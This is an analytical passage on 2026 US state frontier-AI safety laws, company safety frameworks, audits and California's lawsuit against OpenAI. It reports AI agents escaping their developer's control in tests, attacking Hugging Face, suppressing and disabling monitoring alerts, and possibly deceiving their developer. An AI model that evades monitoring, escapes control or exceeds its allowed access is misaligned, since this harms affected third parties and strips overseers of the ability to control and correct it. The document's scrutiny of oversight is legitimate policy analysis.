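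A published framework can show what a company has promised and which questions it has avoided, but not whether the reviewers meet and have enough time, or whether managers listen to them. Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in 2025 that enforcement of SB 53 would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The allegations so far fit that prediction. Watchdogs based them on comparisons of frameworks with safety reports and test scores, which would not reveal a skipped committee meeting.

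### What changed after January 2026

Zhu's study of earlier revisions found that most changes weakened or removed a commitment. The revisions since SB 53 took effect are more mixed, and some of the most important changes affect where a promise appears rather than its wording.

Google strengthened several commitments in version 3.1. It added a lower set of thresholds, so that it now assesses and reduces some risks before they become severe. It also raised the recommended security level for models that could help someone do serious harm. According to the GovAI review, the new measures include dedicated teams for insider risks, background checks and a 24-hour response service. But Google can accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate. For instance, it could decide that matching the security of other models with similar capabilities is enough, which would be a weak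 standard if competitors' security is poor.

Google narrowed one promise in version 3.1. Under the version that Gallagher quoted in the Deep Think dispute, new capabilities or a material increase in performance were enough to trigger new evaluations. Google now fully assesses an updated model only if it also believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable, so a large jump in a test score would no longer be enough. Google also added a routine check for such changes after each round of further training, so it may notice more of them. But critics who think an assessment was required would now have to dispute Google's belief about the risks as well as the model's performance.

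In its list of changes, Google says it "included more detail on our risk management process," which is accurate but would not alert anyone to the new condition. Google explains the purpose of the higher security level but gives no reason for most of the other changes, although SB 53 requires a justification for any material change. The GovAI reviewer notes that this was the only version Google released without a press release. The list also records the first description of Google's internal governance structure, which is likely an effect of the new laws.

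OpenAI could reduce its legal commitments without weakening the Preparedness Framework. The legal document it published in May left out the safeguards that had caused the February dispute. The document's second cybersecurity tier covers models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, but it includes no particular safeguard against deceptive behavior. OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations for all its models. If the company released GPT-5.3-Codex again under this document, the Midas Project would have trouble identifying a broken promise.

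Anthropic made the largest change to a voluntary policy. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective February 24, 2026, dropped the commitment to pause development if the company could not meet its safety requirements. Two months earlier, Anthropic had said that SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Anthropic dropped this commitment openly, but the law's rule on justifying changes did not apply because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

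Gallagher quotes the two main reasons Anthropic's staff gave. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead." Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that the old version had created enormous pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting that they had them could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

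Karnofsky's argument is serious, and it applies to laws as well as voluntary policies. If crossing a threshold automatically stops a project, the people testing a model will be under pressure not to find that it has crossed the threshold. Under the new policy, Anthropic instead publishes risk reports every three to six months, which do not block a release whatever they contain. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment," but agrees that the reports should be more honest and complete because they do not block releases.

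Having someone outside the company measure models against the threshold could also reduce the pressure. Anthropic has moved partly in that direction with its external reviews, but a reviewer who finds a serious danger still can't stop the release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.1 on April 2, five weeks after version 3.0, and kept the same structure of risk reports and external review.

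OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its practices after the Hugging Face incident, before it had rewritten its framework. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, cites the incident and early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Some work on Astra continued under stricter security rules. That was consistent with OpenAI's promise to halt development only if those rules amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI did not directly address whether they did.

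OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Its legal document states that "environments are continuously monitored," but that sentence is in a passage about protecting model weights and other assets, so OpenAI could say it refers to ordinary computer security, not to watching for misbehavior by the models.

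OpenAI's new monitoring rules are far more specific about authority than anything in its legal document. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected to pause the activity." OpenAI could write a similar rule for releases. The monitoring rule currently appears in a company announcement, which the duty to follow the published framework probably does not cover.

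Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Until a company finishes such a rewrite, its public documents can lag behind its practice, even if that practice is improving.

A company's published documents can also lag behind changes in its organization. In August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and given the work to senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded the team, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). A spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The public can learn more about who is in charge from that statement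 to a news site than from the responsibility section of the legal document. The document mentions a Head of Preparedness only as one of the people who may suggest changes to the text.

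## Enforcement, New York's new office and Illinois's return to audits

By early December 2026, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, no lawsuit or penalty under it had become public. California had sued a large developer, but apparently under older laws. New York was preparing for RAISE to take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois had passed a law that copies most of SB 53 and adds the outside audit requirement that California and New York had dropped.

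### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. His office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The complaint alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law and asks the court to end a public nuisance (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The complaint describes about 700 AI agents attacking Hugging Face for roughly two and a half days.

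Neither Xinhua nor Boone (2026), in the Associated Press report *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, mentions SB 53. A breach of SB 53 could still form part of such a case, because the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and a company that departs from its published framework has broken state law.

Bonta had practical reasons to use the older laws. They let him ask for court orders, which SB 53's penalty section does not mention. They also cover conduct that falls well short of a catastrophic risk, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. He can also challenge OpenAI's general promises about safety as deceptive without proving that the company broke a particular sentence of its framework.

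Xinhua reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted one violation per defendant for each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum SB 53 allows for a single violation. But a court might count differently, and the state is also seeking restitution and any profits from the alleged violations.

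The allegation most relevant to internal governance concerns how many incidents OpenAI disclosed. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but it had made only 27 of those cases public. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30.

Bonta also cites OpenAI's report, from early October, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it manages catastrophic risks from models that get around oversight, and to follow that description. It sets no standard for how well the monitoring must work.

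OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

A case under SB 53 could still follow. Bonta's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. It had given Fortune (2026) a similar general assurance in February, after the Midas Project complained about GPT-5.3-Codex.

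### What California has set up and what it might add

SB 53 made the Office of Emergency Services responsible for receiving reports of critical safety incidents from companies and the public. Little is public about how the office handles them. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* still listed how to sort incident information and how detailed companies' frameworks should be among the early design choices facing the state. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the report, has since gone to work for the office.

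The office may not receive many reports. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to report the July break-in because California's SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

That summary omits a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, which the law also covers if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception, so the state could argue that the exception for tests does not apply. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI, and they may only have exploited a software flaw.

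Senator Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong. He said he had worked with Newsom on a bill that would be "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign," and that the work was not finished.

California passed legislation on AI audits in 2026, but it seems not to have changed SB 53's governance duties. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reported on September 10 that Newsom had signed two bills on audits and independent assessments of AI systems. One of them appears to be Senator McNerney's SB 813.

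Eight days later, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes in the law that would require independent verification of companies' safety frameworks, which suggests that the new bills did not already require it. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he also wanted recommendations on outside evaluations, an emergency "kill switch" for models, and a duty to report a wider range of incidents in which companies lose control of a model. The deadline was November 16, the same day Bonta sued OpenAI. Newsom had raised the possibility of a special legislative session.

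Newsom's AI executive order revives parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier. He named four advisers: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026). One proposal under consideration would place independent third parties inside AI companies to verify the companies' frameworks and assess their safety evaluations.

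An embedded reviewer could learn within days that a chief executive had skipped a promised committee review, while an annual auditor might find out long after the release. The embedded reviewers' effectiveness would depend largely on whether they could attend the meetings and report what they saw to the state. Neither Kuang's account of the order nor the governor's announcement includes a proposal to put a senior person in charge of compliance. The agencies' recommendations will not bind companies until the legislature acts.

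### New York prepares to enforce RAISE

New York's new office is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On September 21, Hochul announced Marc Gilman, its first full-time employee, as deputy director for RAISE. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes him as a technology lawyer who teaches compliance at Fordham and formerly ran compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company.

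This background suits much of what the office will have to judge under the governance clause. Deciding whether a company has described its review process in detail depends more on experience with how companies organize compliance than on knowledge of how to test a model for biological risks, though the office will need both. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that Department of Financial Services staff with experience in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law, and that DIGIT would hire more people in the following weeks and months.

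DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and large developers must register by January 1. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit, led by Cristy Phillips. According to EconoTimes, the unit will pursue violations of RAISE and other AI safety laws, help other investigators in the office and develop policy proposals. It was still hiring in mid-November.

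Only James's unit can sue a company for breaking its framework. If DIGIT's staff find a framework's account of governance too vague, they will have to write a rule, refer the matter to the attorney general or persuade the company to improve the account.

Spangler reports that James's office also issued an alert in September about a whistleblower portal, where technology workers can tell the office about dangerous and possibly illegal AI development. The portal partly makes up for the lack of whistleblower clauses in RAISE. But it takes reports outside the company, and RAISE doesn't guarantee employees a way to reach the company's own directors.

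No proposed rule on governance has come to light. Neither WRFA's summary of Hochul's announcement nor EconoTimes' account of the November steps mentions one. Unless DIGIT issues guidance in December, companies will have to decide for themselves what "in detail" requires in their first New York frameworks.

Hochul said she would explore ways to build on RAISE in the coming months, and that the state could look into safeguards such as a kill switch. Somebody in the company would need the authority to use it. Like SB 1047, a law could require the technical means to shut down a model without specifying who gives the order.

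### Illinois's audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on the same ten subjects, including "instituting internal governance practices." Illinois follows California in requiring a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, and omits New York's requirement to do so "in detail."

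From 2028, the law also requires an annual independent audit. The auditor checks compliance with all of section 10, including the duty to follow the framework. A company may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not tie payment to the results. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety.

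The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The report must describe whether the company has substantially complied and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel." The same wording appeared in the audit clause of California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and in the first version of New York's RAISE Act, before legislators cut the audit.

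SB 1047 required a company to designate senior personnel and had an auditor assess whether they had any power. Illinois has the auditor assess whether a company has designated such people and whether they have any power, but section 10 doesn't require either. The clause also describes these people as "responsible for such implementation," although nothing earlier in the sentence mentions implementation. It reads as if it was copied from another bill without the duty that the auditor was meant to check.

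| | SB 1047 | Illinois's SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2028 |
| Must the company put senior staff in charge of compliance? | Yes | No |
| Does the auditor assess their "designation and empowerment"? | Yes | Yes |
| Must the company's promises be specific enough to check? | Yes | No |
| What governs the audit? | Binding rules from a state agency | Generally accepted auditing standards and best practices |
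| What can the attorney general see? | The full report, on request | A redacted copy; access to the full report is unclear |

The clause may still have more effect than a duty only to designate someone. Having nobody in charge of compliance would not itself violate section 10, but the auditor would have to discuss the gap in a detailed assessment. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. Many companies would probably rather appoint someone before the first audit than publish that finding. The auditor could also criticize a company for giving an executive the title but no authority, which would not happen under a law that required only a name.

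The audit would also catch the skipped committee review at the hypothetical company described earlier. An auditor could compare the committee's minutes with the release date and report that the chief executive's decision to skip the promised review was a material deviation. If the company had published only the vague statement that "leadership considers safety before each release," the auditor could not report a deviation. But the auditor would still find it hard to write a detailed assessment of internal controls without mentioning that the committee existed and that the chief executive had ignored it.

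Redactions could weaken this. As in California, a company may remove trade secrets, perhaps including its decision procedures, from what it publishes. The law gives the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency access to the report "with redactions." Another clause exempts any unredacted copy they hold from public records requests. Legislators evidently thought the state might obtain one, but the law does not explain how.

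### Whether Illinois goes further on staff reports

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* states that Illinois goes beyond California in protecting whistleblowers. It cites an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and quarterly summaries for officers and directors.

Section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, which sets out SB 53's internal reporting channel, already requires all of these. Illinois's definition of "covered employee" also matches California's.

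The firm lists one other feature, employees' access to the Illinois attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, which lets them report outside the company but doesn't add to the company's internal duties. On the features the firm lists, Illinois's internal channel matches California's. The firm is right that Illinois goes beyond New York, which has no such channel. Illinois requires the channel from January 1, 2027, a year before it requires the framework and the audit.

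### Arguments over adding audits

The main argument for audits is that a published framework consists of a company's claims about itself. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The law's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, said in a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats that safeguards should be in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs." The Carnegie Endowment report argues that California will also have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

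The OpenAI case gives this argument some support. If the complaint is accurate, the state learned of more than 50 undisclosed incidents only after an attack on another company led to an investigation. An auditor with access to testing records might have found some of them earlier. But an auditor in Illinois checks compliance with the framework and the other duties in section 10, so the report might not include incidents that involved no violation of either.

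*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This argument works better against fixed technical standards than against audits like the one in Illinois, because the auditor mostly applies rules that the company wrote and can update as its technology changes.

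A more practical objection is that few firms know how to audit AI safety practices. Illinois relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices," which are well developed for financial accounts but much less so for AI safety. Two competent auditors could disagree about whether an executive is "empowered." MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise. California's legislators had wanted to wait until 2030 to start audits, but they later dropped the requirement.

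Independence is also a concern, because the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Illinois bans payment that depends on the result, but the audit provisions don't stop a company from replacing a critical auditor the following year. An auditing firm would have a strong reason to keep each client, because there are only a handful of large developers to work for.

Illinois's audits could also affect enforcement in California and New York, whose legislatures declined to require audits. A company will probably use one framework everywhere, and its audit report will be public. If an auditor finds that the company skipped a review promised in its framework, the attorneys general of California and New York could use that finding as the starting point for their own cases.

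### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress could override all of these duties but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). Dunne credits President Trump's executive order that December with rolling back or narrowing legislation in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it did not stop the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

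The proposal that would most directly affect internal governance is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. It would replace the state laws with a national system. Developers would report on their risk mitigation and safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would license independent organizations to audit them.

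The draft would therefore extend audits nationwide but end the state duties to publish and follow a framework, unless Congress wrote similar duties into the federal law. Licensing could also help settle who is qualified to audit. Dunne's summary describes required disclosures about risks and incidents but mentions none about who in a company makes decisions or whether anyone senior is responsible.

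Illinois has tried to protect its audit requirement in case a weaker federal standard appears. Section 17 in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) lets a company comply by following a federal standard that the state has designated. To qualify, the standard must require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. But the section describes these as audits of risk assessments and incident reporting, so a federal standard might qualify even if its audits did not cover internal controls or senior personnel. The condition also applies only to standards that Illinois chooses to accept, and Congress could still override the whole law.

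OpenAI favors a national law but has supported the versions of the bills passed in New York and Illinois. It calls its strategy "reverse federalism," in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national standard. Calvin, who worked on SB 1047, said this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me," according to The Next Web. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wants mandatory safety standards and expects a chance to pass them in early 2027, when a new Congress takes office.

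Congress was deadlocked in August. The White House had not softened its position by September, when an official told Spangler that "the most restrictive States should not dictate national AI policy." For now, companies have to prepare for New York's January deadline and the first Illinois audits a year later.
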